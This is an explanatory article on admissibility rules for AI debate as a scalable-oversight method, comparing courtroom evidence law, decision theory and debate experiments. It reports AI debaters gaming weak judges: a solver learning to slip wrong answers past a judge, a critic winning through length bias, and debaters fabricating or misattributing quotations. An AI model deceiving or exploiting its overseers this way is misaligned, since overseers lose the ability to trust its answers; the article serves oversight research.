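# Admissibility rules for evidence and argument in AI debate

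## AI debate and what an admissibility rule does

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Researchers classify debate as a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback to systems more capable than their supervisors. An admissibility rule governs what the two sides may present to the judge, much as the law of evidence governs what a jury may hear. A rule might bar appeals to pity or unchecked quotations.

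### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced AI debate. Two debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debates take place during training, and afterwards a user can take the trained system's answer without running a debate.

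Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob regains the lead by replying that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can think of nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. Many relevant points are never raised, including how pleasant Alaska is in summer. The debate follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments, but Irving and colleagues argue that this path is evidence about the whole tree if both players are strong.

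Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time, roughly a time that stays manageable as the question q gets longer. Alone, H can settle the questions in the class P. If one system may offer a supporting argument x, H can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning "there is an x that convinces H", which make up the class NP. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that the first debater wins only with an x that still convinces H whatever the opponent's reply y. If the number of rounds grows polynomially with the length of the question, a debate played optimally can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Real debaters don't play optimally and real judges make mistakes, and Irving and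 colleagues offer the result only as an analogy.

In practice, debate requires that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as "AI safety via debate" puts it. The paper treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in one setting and fail in another. If some kind of misleading statement still persuades judges after the opponent has answered it, the claim fails for that kind, and keeping such statements from the judge is one possible remedy.

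A small experiment by Irving and colleagues had rules about what the judge could see. Two AI debaters looked at a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. One debater committed to the true digit and the other to a false one, and then they took turns revealing single pixels. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels, and debate raised this to 88.9%. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, and Irving and colleagues note that debate cannot work without some such guarantee. The debaters could also reveal only nonzero pixels, the ones that make up the stroke of the digit. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because this second rule stopped an honest debater from refuting a false 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

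### Where the research stands in 2026

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert advises the judge without an opponent and the experimenter assigns that expert the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates one system's output without anyone criticising it. This comparison may make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that having to defend an answer it would not endorse can make the consultant artificially weak, so in that paper's version the consultant argues for the answer it produced itself.

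Results so far are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They report that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but that without this information gap it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. In their own experiments, the debaters had no hidden text, and people made 507 judgments about little-known scientific and technical developments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The judges were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the second change falls short of the usual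 threshold for statistical significance.

Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A critic who could agree or disagree with the proposed answer helped the judge in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the other two pairings, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise.

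The most direct argument for restricting debaters comes from training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems as both solver and critic, with a weaker AI model as judge. They sampled the judge eight times per problem and split the reward in proportion to its votes. If six of the eight favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A solver trained without a critic learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. In preliminary runs, however, the critic's texts kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A word limit stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is "probably the default result"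 of debate training unless something restricts the players.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, lists further conditions that would have to hold before a developer could rest a safety argument on debate. The debaters must not hold back strategies that would earn them reward. The protocol must defeat obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither side can find with feasible computation. The human input must also reward correct answers reliably enough. Admissibility rules mainly concern the last condition, since their purpose is to protect the judgment of whoever decides the debate.

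### The missing letter

Suppose that in a long story, a letter disappears from a writing desk, and two debaters argue before a judge about who took it. One blames the niece and the other blames the gardener. Both debaters have the full text, but the judge has read none of it. The story never names the culprit, but a careful reader of the whole text can work out who it was, so an experimenter can mark the judge's verdict right or wrong.

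The niece has a key to the desk. Bootprints under the study window match the gardener's boots. The cook says the stable boy told her he saw the gardener burning paper. Years ago, another employer dismissed the gardener for stealing. The judge learns of this evidence only if a debater brings it up, and has to take the debater's word for it unless the protocol provides a check, such as verified quotations, which a tool has matched with the text.

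### Admissibility, weight and the other rules of a debate

Admissibility is whether an item may go before the judge at all. Weight is how much an admitted item should move the judge, and that is for the judge to settle. If a rule bars the gardener's old dismissal, the judge decides without ever hearing of it. If no rule bars it, the judge hears of it and may still conclude that an old theft tells us little about this letter. (In formal argumentation theory "admissible" has a separate technical sense: a set of arguments is admissible when its members do not attack one another and together they counterattack every argument that attacks one of them.)

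Advice to the judge affects how much weight the judge gives an argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a debate protocol as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. Admissibility rules are among the constraints on the debaters, and advice is part of the instructions for evaluation. Irving and colleagues rely mostly on advice. They would instruct the judge to punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, and to hold one exposed flaw against a debater even if the debater's other points still stand. They also foresee that if Bob makes two points and Alice shows that one is misleading, the judge may be tempted to go on believing the other if it is emotionally convincing. Unlike advice, exclusion can remove material the judge has already read, but it also removes any real information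 in that material.

Rules about turn order apply regardless of what the debaters say. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time because earlier work found that judges could favour whoever spoke second. This changes when the judge hears about evidence such as the gardener's boots, but doesn't exclude any of it.

Length limits are harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques, with a penalty proportional to the excess. Such a limit treats a sound critique and a slanderous one of the same length alike, so it isn't an admissibility rule. But Kenton and colleagues concede that it kept the critic from saying enough, or from saying it with enough nuance, and the judge doesn't see what a debater has no room for, just as if a rule had barred it.

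Some requirements on content come closer to admissibility rules, though nobody has called them that. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep every argument consistent with an assigned general stance, so that the two sides would not end up stating the same position in different words. This rule limits what a debater may argue, but it was part of the debaters' instructions, whereas in court someone rules on each item.

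### The starting point in law

Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and that fact matters to the outcome of the case. Under Rule 402, relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule or law excludes it, and irrelevant evidence is inadmissible.

The first half of the relevance test is easy to state in terms of probability. If H is the hypothesis that the niece took the letter and E is an item of evidence, then E is relevant to H when P(H | E) differs from P(H), that is, when learning E should change the probability of H by any amount. The niece's key passes, even if it should only move the judge from 50% to 52%. The gardener's dismissal also passes, since a person who has stolen before is perhaps a little more likely to have stolen again. A passage showing that the gardener's roses won a prize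 also makes a fact more probable, but that fact has no bearing on the letter, so the passage fails the second half of the test. Almost everything a sensible debater would want to use passes both halves, so most of the law of evidence consists of exceptions that keep out relevant items because the people deciding the case might misuse them.

In a jury trial, the judge rules on what the jury may hear, and the jury decides what happened based on what it has heard. The term "judge" can be confusing here because the judge in an AI debate does the jury's job. The counterpart of the courtroom judge is a gatekeeper, meaning whoever or whatever applies the admissibility rules before material reaches the debate's judge. The debaters have roughly the same role as the opposing lawyers.

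The basic debate game has no gatekeeper. If it is to have admissibility rules, then either someone must fill that role or the debaters must keep to the rules themselves. Leaving the screening to the judge defeats much of the purpose, since the judge would have to read about the gardener's dismissal in order to decide not to read about it. (Courts do live with this arrangement when a case has no jury.)

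AI debate also differs from a trial in how the sides are chosen. Lawyers argue for the side that hired them, but Irving and colleagues let each debater choose its answer, even the same answer as its opponent, so neither is assigned to mislead the judge. Many experiments assign the sides instead, which makes them more like a trial. In the letter example, one of the two debaters must be defending a falsehood.

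### O'Keefe's proposal

Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2020, while working at OpenAI, that AI debate should borrow from the law of evidence. He had earned his law degree at Harvard the year before and is now Managing Director of Research at LawAI, an institute for legal research on AI (LawAI, *Cullen O'Keefe*). He reasoned that courts are one of the few places where people with a lot at stake argue before a human decider under strict limits on what they may say. Parliaments and election campaigns also hold high-stakes debates, but with fewer limits and less emphasis on truth.

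He saw two uses for the law's experience. The first is as a list of arguments to watch for. Courts restrict using a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it, which would cover the gardener's dismissal. They also restrict out-of-court statements, which would cover the cook's report of what the stable boy told her. If arguments like these have misled juries, researchers might look for them in debate transcripts too.

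The second use is to build such rules into the debate, and O'Keefe suggested two ways to do this. Developers could train debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, so the debater who blames the gardener would learn not to mention the dismissal. Or a mediator could screen the arguments and strike any mention of the dismissal before the judge saw it. The proposal is brief and reports no test of either approach. The word limit that Kenton and colleagues later used is an example of the training approach, but a program can check that rule by counting words. Recognizing an argument from character takes judgment, whether a mediator does it or whatever assigns the training penalty.

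Rohin Shah summarised the proposal in *Newsletter #110* of his Alignment Newsletter and called it "eminently sensible", but added that the law of evidence is specialised to arguments about guilt and innocence and may not carry over to everything people want from debate. The missing letter example fits the law of evidence easily because it resembles a trial, with a culprit and two suspects. A debate about an error in a mathematical proof has no suspects, so a rule on character evidence would have nothing to exclude.

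## Whether a truth-seeking debate should exclude anything

If the only aim of a debate is a correct verdict, the obvious reason to admit everything is that the judge can give worthless material no weight. Anyone who wants to exclude relevant material has to explain how the judge could decide more accurately without it.

### The argument for exclusion

Each kind of excluded material needs its own explanation. The gardener's old dismissal is character evidence, and excluding character evidence makes sense only if five premises hold.

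1. Judges misweigh the material. They take an old theft as stronger evidence about the letter than it is. An experiment in which news of past offences moved judges about as far as it should would refute this.
2. The error is predictable from the kind of material. If judges overrated some old offences and underrated others, with no pattern that anyone could state beforehand, a rule about the whole kind would be no use.
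3. The opponent cannot correct the error within the debate. The debater who blames the niece can answer that the theft was years ago and that the gardener has been honest since. If judges who hear that answer end up roughly where they should, the rule is unnecessary.
4. Exclusion loses less than it saves. The dismissal carries a little real information, and in some stories the old thief is the culprit. If verdicts over many debates got worse once all such evidence was gone, this premise would be false.
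5. Someone can apply the rule more reliably than the judge can weigh the item. A gatekeeper has to recognise character evidence when a debater only hints at it. The premise fails if the gatekeeper's mistakes cost more correct verdicts than the judge's own would have.

These are claims about particular judges and debaters, so the argument may hold for character evidence but not for hearsay, or with one AI model as judge but not another. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge preferred long critiques, which fits the first two premises. The premise about the opponent is harder to establish in a debate than in consultancy, because in a debate the opponent has a strong reason to answer a misleading point.

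### The case for hearing everything

The English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham argued in *Rationale of judicial evidence, specially applied to English practice* (1827) that courts should exclude almost no evidence, except where the delay and expense of obtaining it would probably outweigh its value. Under this position, usually called free proof, whoever decides the facts may hear anything relevant and give it whatever weight seems right. English law in Bentham's time barred witnesses with a financial stake in the outcome, on the ground that they would be tempted to lie, and Parliament abolished that bar in 1843. The same bar would silence both sides of an AI debate, since each debater has a stake in winning. Distrust of a witness justifies giving the testimony less weight, but excluding it altogether requires a further argument.

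The mathematical version of this position is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, summarises it, a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. (Torsell finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.) Write a for an act, U(a) for its utility and e for what the agent might learn. Then

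Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)].

The left side is the expected utility of looking at the evidence before choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing at once. The act that seemed best beforehand is still available after every possible e, so looking first cannot lower expected utility.

Suppose the judge is 70% confident that the gardener took the letter and may read one more page of the story without penalty. The judge expects the page to raise that confidence to 90% with probability 2/3, or lower it to 30% with probability 1/3. Without the page, the judge blames the gardener and expects to be right 70% of the time. With it, the judge blames the gardener in the first case and the niece in the second, and expects to be right 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 70%, or about 83% of the time. If the page could only have moved the judge's confidence to 75% or 65%, the judge would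 have blamed the gardener either way, and reading it would have done no harm.

The philosopher Skyrms points out that the theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will update by conditionalisation (replacing P(H) with P(H | e) on learning e) and that it will then choose the best act. He illustrates the first condition with a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. A judge who overrates old thefts also updates incorrectly, though the error is much milder.

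In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) proved that the theorem also covers uncertain evidence, where agents learn things only as more or less probable. An ideal judge would therefore want to see even a quotation that might be fake. Philosophers have proposed exceptions. Schwarz describes a reader who would rather not know the villain of a crime novel, because knowing would spoil the book, and Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false. The standard defence, which Wheeler calls "Bayesian lore" in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, is that in apparent exceptions, learning has a hidden drawback. Spoilers don't matter to a debate's judge, but reading and checking evidence take effort, and one argument for exclusion depends on that.

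Economists have a separate argument for openness, based on what competing parties will reveal. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the central condition, which is that whatever the truth is, some informed party must want it known. The letter debate meets this condition because one debater gains if the niece did it and the other gains if the gardener did. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough when the person deciding is unsophisticated or poorly informed, as a debate's judge usually is. They are more hopeful when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, and in a zero-sum debate those interests are completely opposed.

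This is a strong argument against most exclusions, but it applies only to verifiable information, which a party can withhold but cannot fake. So even free proof needs some check on what debaters say about a story the judge has not read.

### When the opponent is enough of a filter

Debate theorists mostly leave it to the opponent to filter evidence and arguments. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, leave lies out of their analysis, reasoning that a debater does not benefit from lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and penalise it. They then ask whether debaters who reveal only true facts will lead the judge to the right answer.

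In their model, a world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is what value some function f of those features takes. The debaters give answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing N features each. The judge starts with accurate prior probabilities, updates on every revealed value, and forms an estimate f̂. The first debater's reward is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁| and the second debater's is the negative of that, so each gains by having an answer closer to the judge's estimate.

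If the answer depends on no more than N features, the debate finds the truth, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on N + 1, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which debates go wrong:

- Some questions are unfair to one side. If the answer is "yes" only when K separate things are all true, the debater arguing "yes" has to show all K, and the other debater just avoids mentioning them.
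- Some debates are unstable. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features equal 1, the judge may stay undecided, or swing back and forth, until the last feature comes out.
- Some evidence is distracting. One debater reveals a fact that seems to settle the matter, and the opponent has to spend one or more turns revealing other facts that explain it away. A debater with enough of these facts can stall until time runs out.

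Exclusion looks most useful against distracting evidence. Suppose the debater who blames the gardener says that the niece left for her aunt's house that morning. The opponent can answer that she missed the train and came back, but only by using up a turn. A gatekeeper who struck the first claim would save that turn. But if the niece did catch the train, the same ruling would exclude a good alibi. To tell the two cases apart, the gatekeeper would already need to know the answer to the question under debate. A longer debate would solve the problem without anyone having to know this.

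Kovařík and Carey consider a second debate about whether a debater has argued fairly, but concede a similar difficulty, that this could be harder to judge than the original question. They also note that a program can stop debaters from repeating the same string of words, but a ban on making the same point in different words needs a judge.

An important weakness of their judge is that it treats the revealed facts as if they had turned up independently, ignoring that a debater chose them. A real judge might make the same mistake, updating on "the gardener was once dismissed for theft" when the proper evidence is "out of everything in this long story, the debater chose to mention an old dismissal". *Statistical evidence and the problem of robust litigation*, a theoretical paper on trials, deals with this situation. Even hard evidence may mislead when a litigant's private information is strong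 enough compared with what the evidence seems to show, and a rule excluding some of it can then be justified. Debaters who have read the whole story have very strong private information, but their opponents know just as much and can tell the judge what was left out.

### How refusing true evidence can help

Two papers by the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein show how a listener can gain by refusing to be persuaded by true and relevant facts. The example in *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) can be adapted to the missing letter. Suppose five equally weighty clues each point to either the niece or the gardener, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and the culprit is whoever most of them point to. Only the debater who blames the gardener speaks, and he may show the judge two clues, which must be genuine.

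If any two clues are enough to win, he wins whenever at least two point to the gardener, and the verdict is wrong in the 10 combinations where exactly two do. A stricter rule puts clues 1, 2 and 3 in one group and clues 4 and 5 in another, and requires two clues from the same group. When three or more clues point to the gardener, at least two of them must be in the same group, so he still wins every case he should. When exactly two do, he wins only if they are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5, so the number of wrong verdicts falls from 10 to 4.

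A pair like 1 and 4 is as true and informative as the winning pairs, but refusing it helps because a debater with a weak case may have no other pair to show, while a debater with a strong case always has one. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a debate in which one side shows a clue and the other side answers with one. The best rule for that debate errs in only 3 combinations, so the opponent helps, but only if the judge's rule makes whether a reply counts depend on the clue it answers. People may already reason a bit like this. When 58 students had to choose between two equally good reports to rebut one about Tuesday's television, 69% chose the report about Wednesday over the one about Thursday.

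The example doesn't justify categories like the law's, though, because its grouping is arbitrary and unrelated to whether a clue is hearsay or character evidence. The gain also comes entirely from the limit of two clues, since a speaker who could show three would never need to win with two.

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who may claim anything and a listener who can check just one fact. For example, a speaker might have two scores from 1 to 5, and the listener should accept the speaker if the scores add up to at least 7. The best rule is to require the speaker to show a score of 5. This rule gives the wrong result in 5 of the 25 possible cases, including rejecting a speaker with two 4s, who should be accepted. A judge with time to check only one quotation may have to accept some unfairness of this kind.

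*Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) focuses on the judge's limited effort. Its juror reasons perfectly well but finds evidence tiring to study. In the paper's example, the juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. Every speed from 0 to 100 is initially equally likely, and the juror loses 100 points for a wrong verdict. An easy item of evidence takes 5 points of effort to study and shows whether the speed was 20 or less. A hard item takes 35 points and shows whether the speed was between 10 and 50.

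| What the juror studies | Chance of a wrong verdict | Expected cost to the juror |
|---|---|---|
| Neither item | 50% | 50 |
| The easy item | 30% | 30 + 5 = 35 |
| The hard item | 10% | 10 + 35 = 45 |
| Both items | 0% | 0 + 40 = 40 |

The juror studies only the easy item, because doing so has the lowest total cost. If the courtroom judge excludes it, the juror's best remaining choice is to study the hard item, and the chance of a wrong verdict falls from 30% to 10%. In the letter debate, the easy item would be the gardener's dismissal, and the hard one would be a comparison of where everyone was at each hour of the day. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judges that checked less once a critic had spoken may have been saving effort in a similar way.

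This argument holds even if judges correctly weigh what they read. The juror in the example draws the right conclusion from the easy item but then stops too soon. However, the argument does not support fixed rules. If the easy item showed only whether the speed was 10 or less, the juror would find it worthwhile to study both items and would never be wrong, so excluding the easy item would do harm. Lester and colleagues conclude that whether to exclude an item depends on all the other evidence in the case, and that giving the courtroom judge broad discretion is likely to work better than general rules.

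They also assume that a court cannot reward jurors for studying the harder evidence. A developer can train or instruct an AI judge to work through every item. This makes exclusion less necessary than in court, at least when the judge is an AI.

Admissibility rules may also change what evidence the parties look for. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, model someone who gathers evidence and can pay a third party to certify it. The person receiving the evidence is better off if certification costs something, but not when the evidence already exists. In Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey's model in *Information Gatekeepers*, if gathering evidence becomes more expensive for one of two adversaries, that side gathers less and the other gathers more. Their laboratory subjects behaved much as the model predicted. An admissibility rule that mainly burdened one debater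 might have the same effect. These effects matter little when both debaters already have the full story, and more when they have to search for sources or run experiments.

### How far the courtroom comparison holds

Legal experience is more mixed than O'Keefe's proposal might suggest. Lester and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška, who observed that only common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, reject informative evidence in the belief that this makes fact-finding more accurate. They attribute this to common-law trials being adversarial. In their model, exclusion cannot improve the verdict if all the evidence fits into one account, so that each item makes the others more worth studying, and if studying more items doesn't make each one more tiring. But when two opposing parties tell competing stories, an easy item from one story can distract from a hard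 item in the other. AI debate also has two opposing parties, so the comparison with common-law trials holds fairly well on this point.

It is less clear that the rules of evidence have become a better way to find the truth. A commenter on O'Keefe's post asked why anyone should think they have, since the rules might have evolved to serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them could have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated goal and that their content fits it, since the relevance test resembles Bayesian reasoning and most exceptions guard against people's departures from it. He added that the legal system mostly pursues its other goals through other rules. For example, time limits on lawsuits serve finality, and requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt reflects a preference for punishing too little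 over too much.

This explains well what the rules are for, but it doesn't answer the worry that their makers were mistaken. Courts seldom find out whether a verdict was right, so a rule that made verdicts worse could survive for centuries. It seems safer to treat the law of evidence as a source of hypotheses about which material misleads people.

O'Keefe agreed that some rules do not aim at truth. Privileges let certain people keep relevant information from the court. The attorney–client privilege protects the relationship between lawyers and their clients, and spousal privileges protect marriages. American courts interpret privileges narrowly because they get in the way of the truth. Bentham questioned even the lawyer's privilege in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, asking why a lawyer whose client has confessed should not have to testify about it. A debate about a fictional letter has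 no confidential relationship to protect, so copying a privilege into it would withhold information without protecting anyone. Debates about real people may involve interests that need protection. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* discusses the apparent conflict between using all one's evidence and anti-discrimination demands, which can require an employer to ignore an applicant's sex. A debate over whom to hire might need such a rule for fairness, but nobody should expect it to make the judge more accurate.

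Another rationale for exclusion applies differently in AI debate than in court. Lester and colleagues summarise an argument by Chris Sanchirico that courts should base punishment on things a potential wrongdoer can control. If the gardener's record is enough to convict him whatever he does, he has less reason to stay honest. In a debate about a story, nobody's honesty depends on the verdict in this way, but the debaters do learn from it. If old scandals win debates, repeated training will teach debaters to look for old scandals instead of evidence about the letter. Exclusion could then be worthwhile even if a single mention of the dismissal did little harm. The debaters can only learn the rule if it is applied consistently, which is a reason to prefer firmer rules than Lester and colleagues recommend for courts. But repeated training also gives debaters many chances to find gaps in the rule.

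AI debaters lack the rights that litigants have. If a gatekeeper wrongly excludes a debater's argument, the only harm is to the accuracy of the verdict, whereas a court that wrongly excludes a defendant's alibi also wrongs the defendant. The gatekeeper can therefore base exclusions on accuracy alone, and a developer can discard the debate and run it again.

Developers can copy the debaters and any AI judge, whereas a court cannot try the same case before the same jury twice. They can give one copy of the judge the debate with the gardener's dismissal and another copy the debate without it, and repeat this over many stories whose culprits they know. This would show fairly directly whether excluding the dismissal helps that judge. They would have to repeat the comparison as training went on, because debaters that can no longer mention the dismissal will start arguing something else. Kovařík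 and Carey suggest a related check, reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If that changes the rewards a great deal, the debate is probably not tracking the truth, whatever material it admits.

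## Authentication and verified quotations

The case for hearing everything holds only if debaters cannot invent facts. Without that limit, the debater who blames the gardener could make up a page on which the gardener confesses. Authentication rules address this by requiring whoever presents an item to show that it is what they say it is. Courts have such a rule, and in the best-known debate experiments a short computer program enforces something similar.

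### What courts require

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that "the item is what the proponent claims it is". The trial judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could believe the item is genuine, not whether it is, and the jury may still conclude that it is a forgery. A party can often meet this standard by calling a witness who recognises the handwriting, or by pointing out details that only the supposed author would have known.

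An authentic document can still contain false statements. Suppose the niece's diary says that she spent the afternoon at the railway station, and her aunt recognises the handwriting. The diary is authentic, but the niece may have lied in it, perhaps because she expected her aunt to read it. Authentication establishes only that the diary is hers. Other rules, mainly the one on hearsay, determine whether the jury may rely on what she wrote.

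The evidence a party needs depends on what the party claims. A lawyer who offers the book as the niece's diary needs evidence that she wrote it, but a lawyer who offers it as a book the police found in her room needs only an officer who remembers finding it there.

The difference between genuine and accurate evidence is less clear when it comes from a machine. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authentication with reliability. A wrong reading from a broken thermometer is still authentic, because it came from that thermometer.

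### AI-fabricated evidence in American courts

Convincing fakes are a problem for such a lenient standard. A mother could sincerely identify her son's voice on an AI-generated recording, and a reasonable jury could believe her. According to the National Law Review, proposals on AI evidence in November 2024 included an amendment to Rule 901 and a new Rule 707.

Proposed Rule 707 is about reliability. Under the wording that Law360 reproduces, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness would have to meet Rule 702's standard for expert testimony if that standard would apply to a witness giving the same evidence. An example is a program's analysis of whether two works in a copyright case are substantially similar. The proposal would do little about a forged recording passed off as real. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) predicted that the committee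 would hold off on a rule for deepfakes, since the existing rules might be flexible enough, but would work on wording in case problems arose.

Neither Rule 707 nor a deepfake amendment had been adopted by late August 2026. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) shows that Rule 707 drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, and that the committee had worked on a possible deepfake amendment at six successive meetings. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June the Standing Committee, which reviews the Advisory Committee's proposals, sent Rule 707 back for further study alongside the deepfake issue. The American Bar Association had called the rule redundant, and the Advisory Committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still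 Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). For now, a federal court that suspects a deepfake has to use the existing Rule 901.

A debate about a fixed text avoids most of this difficulty. The gatekeeper in the letter debate has the whole story and can look up any passage, whereas courts often have no undisputed original to compare with a suspect recording.

### How the quotation tool works

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, describe a tool that does this automatically. Their debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. In the letter debate, the tool would work as follows.

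1. The debater writes an argument and puts tags around any words copied from the story. The debater who blames the gardener might tag "his boots were thick with clay".
2. The tool converts the tagged words and the story to lower case and strips the punctuation from both. It then searches the story for exactly those words in that order.
3. If the tool finds them, it marks the passage as a verified quotation. If not, it marks the passage as unverified. It ignores any quotation that the debater has not tagged.
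4. The judge reads the argument with these marks, under an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

The debaters' instructions explain the check. They also say that repeating a quotation brings no advantage and that debaters should point out when an opponent's argument lacks direct quotations.

The tool prevents a debater from presenting an invented confession as verified. It also catches changed words and phrases from different pages joined into one quotation, because the joined words do not occur together in the story. An honest debater who miscopies a word gets the unverified mark too. Because the tool strips punctuation, a punctuation slip alone does not make a quotation unverified, but the tool also does not detect some changes of meaning. If a constable asks the niece, "You were in the study?", a debater could quote this as a statement and the tool would still find a match.

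The mark establishes less than Rule 901 requires. Suppose a debater writes that the niece confesses, "I took it and burned it", when the cook says this about a spoiled pie. The tool still verifies the quotation because the words are in the text. In court, a lawyer who offered the words as the niece's confession would have to produce evidence that she said them, whereas in the debate the opponent has to point out who was speaking.

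Paraphrases also go unchecked. The debaters in these experiments could describe the story however they liked, and the judge had to decide whether to believe a description that came without a quotation. In court, by contrast, the "best evidence" rule (Rule 1002) normally requires a party to produce the original document to prove what it says, so a witness usually can't just describe it.

Failing verification also has milder consequences than failing authentication in court. An item that fails Rule 901 does not reach the jury, but an unverified quotation stays in the transcript, marked as unverified. The judge then has to disregard something it has just read, and model judges do not always succeed. A stricter tool could delete unverified quotations, but then an honest debater could lose an important piece of evidence by miscopying one word.

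### Human debaters with certified quotations

The first experiment in which debate helped judges on a realistic task of this kind used human debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on the debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The experiment used questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset of long texts, that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters.

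A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted quotations in yellow so the judge knew they were word for word, and listed them in a side panel in the order they appeared in the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In consultancy, the single expert had twice as much space, so the judge could read the same amount per round.

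The judges tried to maximise a score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped at once and declared the answers equally likely would score −1. A judge who continued twice and ended 80% confident in the right answer would score about −0.42. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and discourages them from prolonging a debate until the debaters have quoted most of the story.

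Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer, so Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because they introduced consultancy several months after the debates had begun. The average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, so the average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by declaring a tie at the start.

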